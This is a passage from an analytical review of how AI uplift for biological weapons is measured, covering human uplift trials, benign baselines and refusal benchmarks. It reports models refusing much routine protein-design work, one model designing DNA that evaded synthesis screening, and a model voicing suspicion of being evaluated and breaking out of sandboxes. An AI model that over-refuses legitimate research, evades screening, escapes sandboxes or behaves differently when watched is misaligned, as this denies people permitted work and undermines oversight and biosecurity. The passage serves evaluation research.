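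One of the original teams illustrates the problem of judging advice. Its members reported that they had got the information they needed from their chatbot, but their plan scored lowest of the twelve.

Walsh also objected that RAND had overstated its result by concluding that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, when it had tested only planning. Mouton and colleagues themselves cite the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who noted that planning to win an Olympic medal is very different from winning one. Sceptics can use this distinction against alarming chatbot transcripts, but it also limits what they can conclude from the RAND study, since a chatbot that adds nothing to a written plan might still help someone in the lab.

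A similar OpenAI experiment with 100 participants found at most a mild, statistically non-significant benefit from GPT-4, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). According to Walsh, critics pointed out that the benefit would have been statistically significant without a correction that OpenAI applied in its analysis.

### SecureBio's reply

In October 2026, scientists at SecureBio, the non-profit organisation that developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), disputed the sceptics' main premise. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term "tacit knowledge" groups together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a whole protocol reliably or recognise common failures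 in weeks to months. By their estimate, only diagnosing undocumented failures takes years to learn. They accept that this kind of expert judgement is a real barrier, but say the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills.

Jia and colleagues cite education figures to support the claim that basic skills are common. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. Some 7,500 students, including teenagers at school, take part each year in iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems. Amateurs have also grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

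A sceptic could answer that most of these people had teachers, working equipment and colleagues to ask, which someone working in secret would lack. But SecureBio estimates that the manual techniques take weeks rather than days without supervision, which is not a very long delay.

A better answer for sceptics is that the project has many stages. Jia and colleagues discuss producing a pathogen, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley insists that a pathogen is not yet a weapon, because each later stage demands different expertise. Errors accumulate here too. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera gives each of seven steps a 50% chance of success, which leaves less than a 1% chance of completing all seven. Competence at the easy steps does not help much if a few hard ones remain.

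Her calculation allows one try per step. With three independent tries per step, the chance of passing each one rises to about 88% and the chance of passing all seven to about 39%. Real attempts are not independent, since a person who doesn't understand a failure will tend to repeat it, and Olvera notes that testing each result adds risks and delays. So the disagreement is largely about how many steps on the simplest route need expert judgement and how soon a failure becomes visible. Neither side can settle this in public without describing the route.

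SecureBio's argument also does not settle whether models are useful. If people can learn the basic skills in weeks without AI, inexperience offers little protection, but a model can add little at that stage. Jia and colleagues say they will address the effect of AI in a later post.

### Useless now, or limited for good

Sceptics often conflate the claim that current models do not make people competent at hard practical work with the claim that text could never supply the missing skill, however good the model. The first claim rests on measurement, so a new model can overturn it, but the second is a claim of principle that new models would not overturn.

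Some recent results on harmless work support the claim about current models. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents records from 20 real projects in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next step. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratories' actual decisions. Both are strong, recent models, so age does not explain the score. But the researchers reworked any task that an AI solved too easily, which lowers scores, and a laboratory's decision may not have been the only sensible one. The agents' responses to one-sentence hints also indicated that they had the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply it.

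There is also evidence against this view. The UK's AI Security Institute has found in internal studies that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further, concluding in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons.

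Whether text can in principle convey tacit knowledge depends on the kind of knowledge. Some of it is judgement that experts could put into words but rarely do. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) argues that a model can infer such judgement from experts' decisions and write it out as steps for beginners. OpenAI tests models for tacit knowledge with unpublished multiple-choice questions whose answers are meant to be known only to people who have tried the work. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model tested scored above 63%, OpenAI's figure for an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would call this definition of tacit knowledge too narrow. Multiple-choice questions cover only what people can put into words, so the test cannot measure muscle memory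 or the habits of a team.

Olvera defends only the claim about the present. "None of these difficulties is permanent," she writes, and she expects AI that watches a user's hands on video, and eventually general-purpose laboratory robots, to take over much of what people now learn by practice. The limits of text would then matter less, because the user would no longer need the skill. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes an early system of this kind in Shanghai, where AI agents turn a written request into a molecular biology experiment and run the instruments. People still built that laboratory, prepared its materials and dealt with some of its breakdowns, so the expertise had moved from the person making the request to the people who kept the machines running.

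## The view that harmful domains must be tested directly

Some evaluators think it is much better to test a model on dangerous tasks with its safeguards off than to infer its dangerous capabilities from harmless work. They would use a benign baseline only where direct testing is impossible. They grant that a model's performance in ordinary biology is some evidence, but they want to know how much a determined person could do with the model on the harmful project itself, and they doubt that any harmless substitute can show this.

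### Steps that harmless work leaves out

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that findings about how AI helps people with constructive work do not readily apply to malicious work. A doctor who consults a model is open about the goal, has clear criteria for success, and works within systems that function as designed, while an attacker hides the goal and looks for weaknesses in systems. Studies of constructive work also usually measure the average gain for typical users, but a safety evaluator needs to know the largest gain a determined user could get.

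Some steps in dangerous tasks have no harmless counterpart. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences, and a student with a harmless project has no reason to evade the screening, so testing a model on harmless work cannot show whether it could help someone do so. Anthropic tests this directly, and reports in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model could design DNA fragments that escaped screening, or fragments that would assemble properly, but could not reliably do both.

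Anthropic has also had trouble interpreting tests on harmless tasks. It tested Claude Opus 4.5 on a set of SecureBio questions about engineering harmless organisms in unusual ways, which it called "weak proxies" for developing novel weapons. The model scored 52%, while biologists with PhDs had scored 14% on a subset of the questions in preliminary tests. Anthropic could not say what score should cause alarm. It expected a model with a low score to be no help in developing a novel weapon, but a high score did not show that a model could help. The company later dropped the questions and relied on experts who probed the model.

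A harmless test can also miss help that a direct test detects. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Both groups did surprisingly well, which left little room for the model to help, and Anthropic saw no uplift. In its trials on planning how to acquire a biological weapon, people using Claude 4 models scored much higher than an internet-only group and made substantially fewer critical errors. This contrast suggests that the harmless test missed some of the help a model can give, but the pilot and the trials used different models, and only the pilot involved hands-on laboratory work.

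### What a direct test involves

The tester first has to remove the safeguards, either by switching off the classifiers around a model, which leaves its trained refusals in place, or by using a helpful-only version, which lacks those refusals too. Developers sometimes sell versions of a model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer restrictions on biology and cybersecurity and is available only to vetted organisations.

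In the acquisition trials, which follow the usual design, participants had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts then graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps. Ideally, the developer also states in advance what result would count as alarming, so that it can't explain that result away afterwards.

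Human uplift trials were rare for a long time. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with running one, which had groups of eight to ten people.

Direct tests are easier in cybersecurity, because a model can search real software for flaws that have already been published, and no volunteers are needed. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports such a test on 1,829 known vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards disabled.

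### The virus-planning trial for Claude Opus 4.5

In Anthropic's best-documented trials, biologists write a protocol for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to make. Deloitte, a consulting firm, designed the task and the rubric. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic recruited people with PhD-level expertise and gave them four days and a helpful-only version of the model. Anthropic decided beforehand that either an average score more than twice the control group's or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 would be an important sign of growing capability.

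| Model | Average score with the model | Average critical failures | Score relative to its own control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 9.57 | 1.32 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 8.36 | 1.82 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 5.8 | 1.97 times |

Opus 4.5 reached neither threshold, but narrowly missed the first. A ratio of 1.97 implies that the control group averaged about 0.34, so the group with the model needed about 0.68 to double that and got 0.668. According to Anthropic's later card for Mythos Preview, the assisted group had ten people and the control group had eleven. If one of the ten had scored about 0.1 higher, the average would have reached the threshold. The groups were too small to distinguish a ratio of 1.97 from one of 2.03.

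The ratio also depends heavily on the control group. The Opus 4 trial allowed only two days, and its control group averaged about 0.27. Against that weaker group, Opus 4.5 would have shown an uplift of about 2.4. That comparison would have been unfair, and Anthropic was right to give each trial its own control group, but it shows how easily the ratio can change while the model's contribution stays the same. The control group's score also caps the ratio. If the highest possible score is 1, a control group at 0.34 limits the ratio to just under 3, and one at 0.5 limits it to 2. Future control groups could score high enough to make the threshold unreachable.

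A single critical failure would probably ruin the protocol, so the average participant still had several errors to fix before theirs was usable. The same model scored almost four times as high as the PhDs on questions about harmless organisms, so anyone relying on those scores would have expected a better result.

### Two trials for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic repeated the virus-planning task for Mythos Preview in 2026. Of the 28 biologists who took part, six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had a helpful-only Mythos Preview. In five further runs, the model worked alone as an agent with extra tools. Summaries that list 33 participants mistakenly include these runs.

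Anthropic reports that the Mythos group wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group. The Mythos protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and all but two protocols had at least four critical failures. The best had two, the same as the best protocol written with Opus 4.6. Mythos therefore improved the average but not the best result, which matters if the concern is the most capable user.

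The average scores are less certain. One reported pair is 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 with the internet alone, while *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, reads Anthropic's chart as ranging from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for the agents. The counts of critical failures are safer to use because Anthropic states them in words, though the Opus 4.5 figure is 5.8 in that model's own card and 5.6 in the later one.

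The agents working alone averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the people using the same model. So the biologists seem to have added little to what the model could write unaided. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a second ratio for such cases, which they call synergy:

S = performance of people with the model ÷ the better of people alone and the model alone.

A value above 1 means that the person and the model together do better than either does alone. A trial can show large uplift but no synergy, in which case the person is mostly passing on the model's work.

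Anthropic also lowered the threshold from 4.5 critical failures to 1.8, so a result now counted as notable only if the assisted group averaged fewer than 1.8. Mythos Preview's 4.3 would have counted as an important sign under the old limit. One reason for the change is that a single critical failure is probably enough to make a protocol fail, and Anthropic had said it might revise the number. It had also rewritten its safety policy and now used the trial to assess help with known weapons, where it judged strong safeguards necessary anyway. But a threshold set in advance is supposed to constrain the developer, and it doesn't if the developer changes it between models.

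A separate trial tested whether Mythos Preview could help people devise a biological catastrophe. Ten PhD-level biologists without weapons expertise had up to 16 hours each to write a detailed plan involving a dangerous biological agent, and several outside experts graded the plans. Anthropic describes no control group, so the trial has no uplift ratio. The result would have counted as notable if the graders had judged at least one plan both credible to carry out and substantially improved by the model, and if the results had stood out from those of earlier models.

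No plan met that standard, and the graders found technical gaps in even the best ones. The task was apparently possible, since Anthropic reports that experts in the field consistently constructed largely feasible scenarios. That comparison makes the low scores much more informative, because they reflect a difference between the model's users and experts rather than a test that everyone fails.

### The trials for Claude Mythos 5.2

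The newest results come from Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of two exercises with 16 participants each, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. A team of phage experts submitted the highest-rated report, but no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again found that the model overestimated the originality of minor variations on existing work.

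Estimated time savings nearly doubled, even though feasibility stayed low. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, and 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. A developer's results would therefore suggest hardly any danger or a lot, depending on whether it reported only feasibility or only time saved.

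thezvi agrees that the model did not cross Anthropic's threshold for help with novel weapons, but objects that nobody outside the company knows what score would have crossed it. The subjects raise another doubt. Bacteriophages do not infect people, so even this trial may have used harmless stand-ins for part of what it set out to measure.

### Experts, novices and the choice of baseline

Public discussion of these risks first focused on novices. When Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, described the worry as "uplifting a novice terrorist", according to TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*. By 2026 attention had moved towards people who already know a good deal. In its card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still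 judged the model to be below the threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

The argument for worrying more about trained people is that they already have laboratory skills and colleagues and can often recognise bad advice, so a model needs to supply only what remains. OpenAI's experiment with GPT-4 was consistent with this argument. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised the accuracy of experts' answers by 0.88 and that of students' answers by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. Testers of Mythos Preview reported that the model helps most in areas the user knows least about, which seems to conflict with that argument. One of them cautioned that users may fail to notice errors outside their own field.

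Uplift expressed as a ratio can hide which group gains more percentage points. Suppose a model raises a beginner's chance of success from 1% to 5%, and a trained team's from 20% to 40%. The model multiplies the beginner's chance by 5 and the team's by only 2, but it adds 4 percentage points for the beginner and 20 for the team. Which group would have more additional successes overall also depends on how many beginners and trained teams would try, and nobody has good figures for that. If a hundred beginners tried for every trained team, the model's help to beginners would produce more successes.

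If experts do matter more, the harmless comparison has to use experts too. We learn little from beginners growing bacteria about what a trained biologist could do with the same model. A better baseline would give PhD-level biologists a harmless project outside their own speciality, with as many steps and hours as the dangerous one and a similar rubric. It might also have to measure how much sooner they finish with the model, rather than whether they finish, because experts may complete the project either way.

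Trials with experts provide stronger evidence about beginners when the experts fail than when they succeed. If biologists using an unrestricted model cannot write a working protocol, people with less training presumably can't either, but the biologists' success would not show whether a beginner could write one.

### Control groups, outcomes and changing models

Researchers who run uplift studies report problems that no choice of task will remove. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 of these researchers in mid-2025 and sorted the problems they described into nine groups. Six of the 16 studies discussed dealt with biology, and others with subjects such as software, medicine and cybersecurity.

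An internet-only control group is hard to arrange. AI is now part of many everyday tools, so participants in the control group may use it unintentionally, which would shrink the measured uplift. If researchers ban all such tools, they compare the model with a way of working that fewer and fewer people use. Anthropic's stated reference point is what people could achieve with the tools of 2023. This keeps the comparison stable across models, but it measures the help from AI as a whole rather than what the newest release adds. Paskov and colleagues list shared conventions for control groups among the remedies.

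Researchers must also choose which outcomes to measure. A study can record only some of the ways a model might help, and those may not be the ones that matter for the decision. Paskov and colleagues suggest standard libraries of tasks so that results from different studies can be compared.

They consider only one of the nine problems specific to language models. Everyone in a drug trial's treatment group gets the same drug, but in an AI trial the provider may update the model or its filters halfway through, so later participants receive a different treatment from earlier ones. Researchers can avoid this by using a frozen version, if the provider offers one, but the results then describe a model that may already be out of date.

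Vaccaro and colleagues would also change the statistics, because most behavioural research guards mainly against false alarms, and here a missed danger is worse. They recommend choosing the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, such as a ratio of 5, and recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. If a study finds no significant difference, they recommend testing whether the data rule out a dangerous effect. Anthropic's virus trials could never have shown a ratio of 5, since the control group for Opus 4.5 already scored about a third of the maximum.

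To keep up with new releases, they suggest predicting uplift from ordinary benchmark scores:

U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ.

Each BM is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is how much the predicted uplift changes with that score. Researchers would estimate the βs from past trials, apply them to new models, and run another trial when the prediction looks worrying or as a spot check. So far they have little data for these estimates. Opus 4.5's card gives three uplift ratios, and an equation with three benchmarks could fit all three perfectly even if it had no predictive value.

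### What direct tests still need

Direct tests use a lot of expert time. The 28 biologists in the Mythos Preview trial had 16 hours each, or 448 hours in all, not counting grading. Partly because trials take so long, Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot of the model and relied on automated tests to check that the released version was similar. The demand for expert time also keeps the groups small. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that most of Anthropic's judgement about that model depended on human testing that may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing chemical weapons.

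Outsiders can check little of this work. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed will probably never be published, for security or commercial reasons. Nuclear testing is the hardest to check, because the US National Nuclear Security Administration evaluates Claude and gives Anthropic only high-level results, which Anthropic does not publish. The proposal to report results before and after safeguards are applied would help with biology, but readers would still have to trust the developer's choice of task and graders.

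"Direct" is also too strong a word, since the trials stop at a written plan or use a safer task. Anthropic calls text-based trials "imperfect proxies" because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. Text-based trials and harmless bench work each leave out something the other includes, and an advocate of bench work could fairly argue that growing real bacteria is closer to some parts of a weapons project than writing a document is.

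Even with safeguards off, a low score may reflect weak elicitation. Participants in the Mythos 5.2 exercises reported significant operational problems, some of which may have come from the product rather than the model. Help Net Security also reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

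A harmless task can help explain a model's failure on a harmful one, even if it is a poor substitute for it. An evaluator could give the same unrestricted model a harmless protocol of similar length, with the same tools and time. A good result would suggest that the tools and prompts worked, so the failure on the harmful protocol would need another explanation.

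## Whether safeguards also lower scores on harmless tasks

Outsiders who test a released model cannot switch off its safeguards, so they need harmless tasks that the safeguards don't block. If a filter blocks some of the harmless tasks too, the model will score lower on them than its ability warrants. This weakens the case that safeguards explain its failures on harmful tasks, and sceptics will mistake some refusals for a lack of skill.

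How much safeguards interfere depends on the subject and the provider. Agents almost never refuse everyday harmless tasks, and beginners doing laboratory work have reported few obstacles from safeguards. But some models refuse most requests for help with ordinary protein design.

### Routine biology and concealed hazards

BioSecBench-Refusal tests whether models miss hazards and whether they refuse legitimate work. Wintermute and colleagues had 14 experts write 61 routine tasks and 46 tasks with a concealed hazard for it. In one routine task, the user asks for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms. In one hazardous task, the user asks for help producing a protein whose attached sequence shows that it is toxic.

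The researchers tested 16 configurations, each combining a model with the software that runs it as an agent. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards. Anthropic's Opus models were the strictest on both. In most configurations, provider filters caused more of the refusals than the models did, and the filters acted before the model had reasoned about the task.

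In a second version of the test, agents only had to judge whether each task was acceptable. With one agent program, the filter around GPT-5.5 still blocked 40% of the routine tasks, the same share as when agents had to do the work. The model's own refusals rose from 4% to 20%. The filter's unchanged block rate is consistent with a filter that reacts to the wording of the tasks, which was the same in both versions.

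Configurations that refused many routine tasks also refused many concealed hazards (r = 0.91). Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that surface wording triggers both kinds of refusal. The evidence is weaker than the r value suggests, because the 16 configurations come from only four providers and eight use Anthropic models. A provider that is strict about all biology would produce the same correlation.

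Each configuration attempted every task in the benchmark three times, for a total of 5,136 runs. About 10% of these runs left no usable result, and the researchers counted them as not blocked. If some were blocked without a recognisable message, the true refusal rates are higher than reported.

Wintermute and colleagues do not claim that an ideal agent would accept every routine task. Some of the work could be misused, and a provider may have decided to block it. Whether a refusal was justified doesn't matter for a benign baseline, because any refusal leaves the model's ability on that task unmeasured.

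### The same design task with different proteins

The routine and hazardous tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal differ in more than their danger. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tried to change only the danger. They wrote 141 prompts about protein design in 47 groups of three. Within a group, the task stays the same and only the target protein changes:

- **Benign:** a human protein with no biosecurity warning in the databases.
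- **Borderline:** a protein from an organism that requires high-containment laboratories (biosafety level 3) or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen.
- **Dual-use:** a toxin, or a protein from an organism that requires the highest containment or that US rules on dangerous biological agents cover.

Nineteen models answered each prompt five times, and three AI judges classified most of the answers. To see which models reliably refuse dangerous requests, the researchers also wrote 15 prompts with an explicitly harmful aim and no defensive purpose. Eight models refused at least 95% of the time on these. Their refusal rates on the main prompts were very different:

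| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 13.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 100% | 67.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 67.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 |

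An evaluator could use these harmless prompts as a baseline for Grok or Gemini with little correction, but not for Kimi, which refuses more than 90% of them.

The last column shows Youden's J, which measures how well a model separates the two kinds of prompt. Weidener and colleagues prefer it to a plain refusal rate. However, the dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, so a low value does not prove that a model is careless. Gemini, for example, refused few of them but 96% of the clearly harmful ones.

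How much safeguards lower scores on harmless tasks depends as much on the task as on the model. On benign prompts, the Claude models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. They also refused every request to make a protein more stable, but only three benign prompts covered that task. If an evaluator switched the baseline from structure prediction to enzyme design, Claude's score would fall sharply even though its skill had not changed.

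A new model version can have the same effect. Opus 4.7 refused benign prompts more than twice as often as Opus 4.6, while both refused 100% of dual-use prompts. Anyone tracking only the score on harmless tasks would have concluded that the model had become much worse at protein design. On a later leaderboard, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, Opus 4.8 refused 57% of benign prompts, but two of the three judges had changed by then, so the apparent improvement over Opus 4.7 is uncertain.

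Models also withheld help without refusing outright. Across all 19 models, about 18% of responses to benign prompts gave only partial help or steered away from the question. A grader would probably mark many of these down for quality, but most of them would not appear in a log of refusals.

### Safeguards that spare harmless work

Stricter safeguards do not have to lower scores on harmless tasks this much. *BioTIER* cites earlier work on 32 models in which the models that blocked more toxic prompts also wrongly rejected more harmless ones. But it also cites a training method that reduced wrongful refusals without making the models less safe.

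SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives a more direct example. While SecureBio was finishing the benchmark, Google added filter blocks to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model's refusals of high-risk prompts rose by almost 30%, and its compliance with permitted prompts did not change. SecureBio concludes that the trade-off is "real but bounded".

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a similar result. The developer's model refused 62.9% of prompts related to catastrophic harm and 67.3% of prompts about research that others could exploit, with only a small loss of accuracy on permitted prompts. However, it let through more than a third of the prompts related to catastrophic harm, and a stricter setting might have reduced accuracy further.

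BioTIER's permitted prompts are also an easier test for a filter than the routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal, many of which contain the vocabulary of virology or toxicology. In that benchmark, the amount by which routine refusals exceeded hazard refusals grew as the organisms required stricter containment, at least up to biosafety level 3. This complicates the choice of a matched benign task, because the more closely a harmless biology task resembles the dangerous one, the better it matches in skill, but the more likely a filter is to block it.

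### Harmless counterparts of agent tasks

Designers of paired benchmarks for agents try to avoid this problem by writing harmless tasks that a safeguard has little reason to block. In *SafeArena*, Tur and colleagues paired each harmful web task with a harmless one. They checked whether agents completed the tasks, and also sorted the agents' behaviour on harmful tasks into four outcomes: immediate refusal, refusal after starting, a failed attempt, and success.

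The tested models date from 2024, so their scores are outdated, but the four-outcome scale is still useful. Qwen-2-VL-72B tried and failed on 77.1% of the harmful tasks that human raters assessed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 18.8% at once and another 45.1% only after it had begun, so a check of its first reply would have missed most of its refusals. However, the scale covers only harmful tasks, so it does not distinguish refusals from mistakes when an agent fails a harmless one.

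The completion score also depends on how the tasks are checked. The paper reports that GPT-4o completed 34.4% of the harmless tasks, but gives both 22.8% and 34.7% for the harmful ones, apparently because an automatic check of the websites produced one figure and an AI judge the other. The gap between harmless and harmful tasks is about 12 points with the lower figure and disappears with the higher one.

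Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), in *AgentHarm*, took more care to keep refusals out of the baseline. They wrote 110 harmful tasks, expanded them into 440 variants, and rewrote each as a harmless task on the same topic. For example, one harmful task has the agent order a forged passport, and its harmless version has the agent report a lost passport to a consulate. They designed the harmless versions to provoke few refusals, and the 2024 models they tested almost never refused them. When the researchers suppressed most refusals of the harmful tasks, scores on those tasks came close to scores on the harmless versions.

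That result supports the safeguards view for tasks like these, which mostly involve searching, writing and sending messages with simulated tools. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the tasks as relatively easy and say they do not amount to dangerous capabilities in themselves. Emailing a forger takes the same skill as emailing a consulate, but a similar inference about laboratory work would need its own evidence.

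*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) reran the AgentHarm benchmark on newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3. Scores on the harmless tasks ranged from about 59% to 83%, and most models refused almost none of them. On the harmful tasks, refusal rates ranged from 35.2% to 94.3%. The harmless half of AgentHarm therefore still works as a baseline for most models, at least with the standard prompts.

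Small changes to the prompt can distort a comparison between dangerous and harmless tasks. Yildirim added a few ordinary sentences in which the user mentions working as a project coordinator and liking films. GPT-5.2's score on the harmless tasks fell from 62.3% to 55.7%, and Opus 4.5's fell from 59.5% to 50.7%. Refusals also increased, which may explain part of the drop, and the extra text may have distracted the models. An evaluator who adds a user profile to only one half of the comparison will also measure the effect of the profile.

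Yildirim's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much refusals lower scores on harmful tasks. GPT-5 mini scored 16.0% on the harmful tasks and refused 44.3% of them. If the refused tasks scored zero, it averaged about 29% on the rest, far below its score of about 75% on the harmless tasks. Something other than recorded refusals must account for most of the gap between 16.0% and 75%, perhaps partial compliance or the harmful tasks being harder.

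The same division gives about 89% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 10.2% and refused 88.6%, well above its 64.2% on the harmless tasks. Haiku may have accepted only the easier tasks, or it may have earned partial credit before refusing, since AgentHarm counts a run as refused if the model refuses at any point. The simple formula for observed success holds only if refused tasks score zero, so evaluators who award partial credit need to report scores separately for refused and unrefused runs.

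The refusal rate in the formula also has to come from the same kind of interaction as the success rate. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* tested eight open-weight models on the same harmful AgentHarm requests, both in ordinary conversation and as tasks to carry out with tools. Refusal rates were 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower with tools. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell from 94.1% to 9.6%. Using a refusal rate from a chat test would therefore overstate how many of an agent's failures are due to safeguards.

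### Answers that are harmless by accident

Some evaluators record only whether an answer was harmful, so they may count a confused answer as a refusal. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) audited answers that had passed as non-harmful. The models had received harmful requests together with web pages and had to answer in a particular language.

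The audit separated genuine refusals from two other outcomes. In a "language deflection", the model declines because it has trouble with the language. In a "realization failure", it gives a generic, confused or incoherent answer that does not do the task. When four small models had to reply in Chinese or Hindi, 40.0% of their audited answers were genuine refusals, and 51.5% were language deflections or realization failures.

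An evaluator who treated all these answers as refusals would have counted two and a half times as many refusals as there were. The models had only 3 to 14 billion parameters, and other models sorted the answers, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a leading model misunderstands an English request. But an evaluator could make the same mistake on any task near the limit of a model's ability, as many laboratory tasks are.

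Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake, treating an effect of safety training as a lack of ability. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o sometimes accepted a harmful task and then did something else, such as writing a post that discouraged self-harm when the task was to encourage it. The model's safety training probably caused this, but an evaluator would have to read the output to distinguish it from a failed attempt.

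Even a genuine refusal gives no information about skill, so anyone who estimates skill from a log of refusals has to make an assumption about how the model would have performed on the refused tasks. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), which examines how stable refusals are inside a model, stresses that it does not test capability.

### Bounds on the gap in skill

In the earlier example, the model succeeded on 20% of harmful tasks and 60% of harmless ones. Suppose the evaluator now finds from a log that the model or its filter refused 30% of the harmful tasks and 10% of the harmless ones. The evaluator wants to know how the model would have done with no refusals.

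If the model would have done as well on the tasks it refused as on those it answered, its underlying success rate is 20 ÷ 70, or about 29%, on harmful tasks and 60 ÷ 90, or about 67%, on harmless ones. That gap of 38 points is almost the same as the observed gap of 40. Safeguards would then explain very little of the difference, even though they blocked three times as many harmful tasks as harmless ones.

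But the refused tasks may not resemble the others. The Claude models in RefusalBench, for example, refused enzyme design far more often than structure prediction, and nobody should assume that the two are equally hard. Without any assumption about the refused tasks, the log gives only limits:

observed success ≤ underlying success ≤ observed success + refusal rate.

At one extreme, the model would have failed everything it refused. At the other, it would have succeeded every time.

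| Assumption about the refused tasks | Harmful | Harmless | Gap in skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| They resemble the answered tasks | 29% | 67% | 38 points |
| All harmful ones would succeed, no harmless ones | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| No harmful ones would succeed, all harmless ones | 20% | 70% | 50 points |

The gap in skill could therefore be anywhere from 10 to 50 points. The width of this range, 40 points, is the sum of the two refusal rates (30% and 10%). In BioSecBench-Refusal, GPT-5.5 and its filter together refused 44% of the routine tasks. Refusing harmless tasks at that rate would by itself create a 44-point range.

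In this example, safeguards cannot explain the whole difference, because a 10-point gap remains even under the assumption most favourable to that explanation. But chance could account for that gap, since with 100 tasks of each kind, the standard error of a difference between 50% and 60% is about 7 points. Even if the gap is real, it could mean that the harmful tasks were harder.

Better logs would narrow the range without any new assumption, especially if they recorded what stopped each task and when. If a filter blocked an answer after the model had finished it, the developer could grade the blocked answer. If the filter acted before the model started, the developer would have to rerun the task without the filter. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* notes that some providers screen finished answers and others use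 different safeguards, but that the benchmark's researchers saw the same block in every case.

Outsiders can learn more by repeating tasks, because models and filters do not always refuse the same task twice. Suppose there are 100 tasks of each kind, and repeated runs get answers to 20 of the 30 refused harmful ones, 5 of them successful. The underlying success rate on harmful tasks must then be between 25% and 35%, and the gap in skill between 25 and 45 points. Complete transcripts would also show how far the model had got before refusing, and whether an answer was a refusal, a misunderstanding or a technical fault.

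The log should also record the date and the versions of the model and its filters. After the first BioSecBench-Refusal results, LatchBio tested Grok 4.6 and found that the version then in service did better than any other model it had tried, and significantly better than versions it had tested earlier. If an evaluator runs the harmless tasks before such an update and the harmful ones after it, the two scores come from different safeguards.

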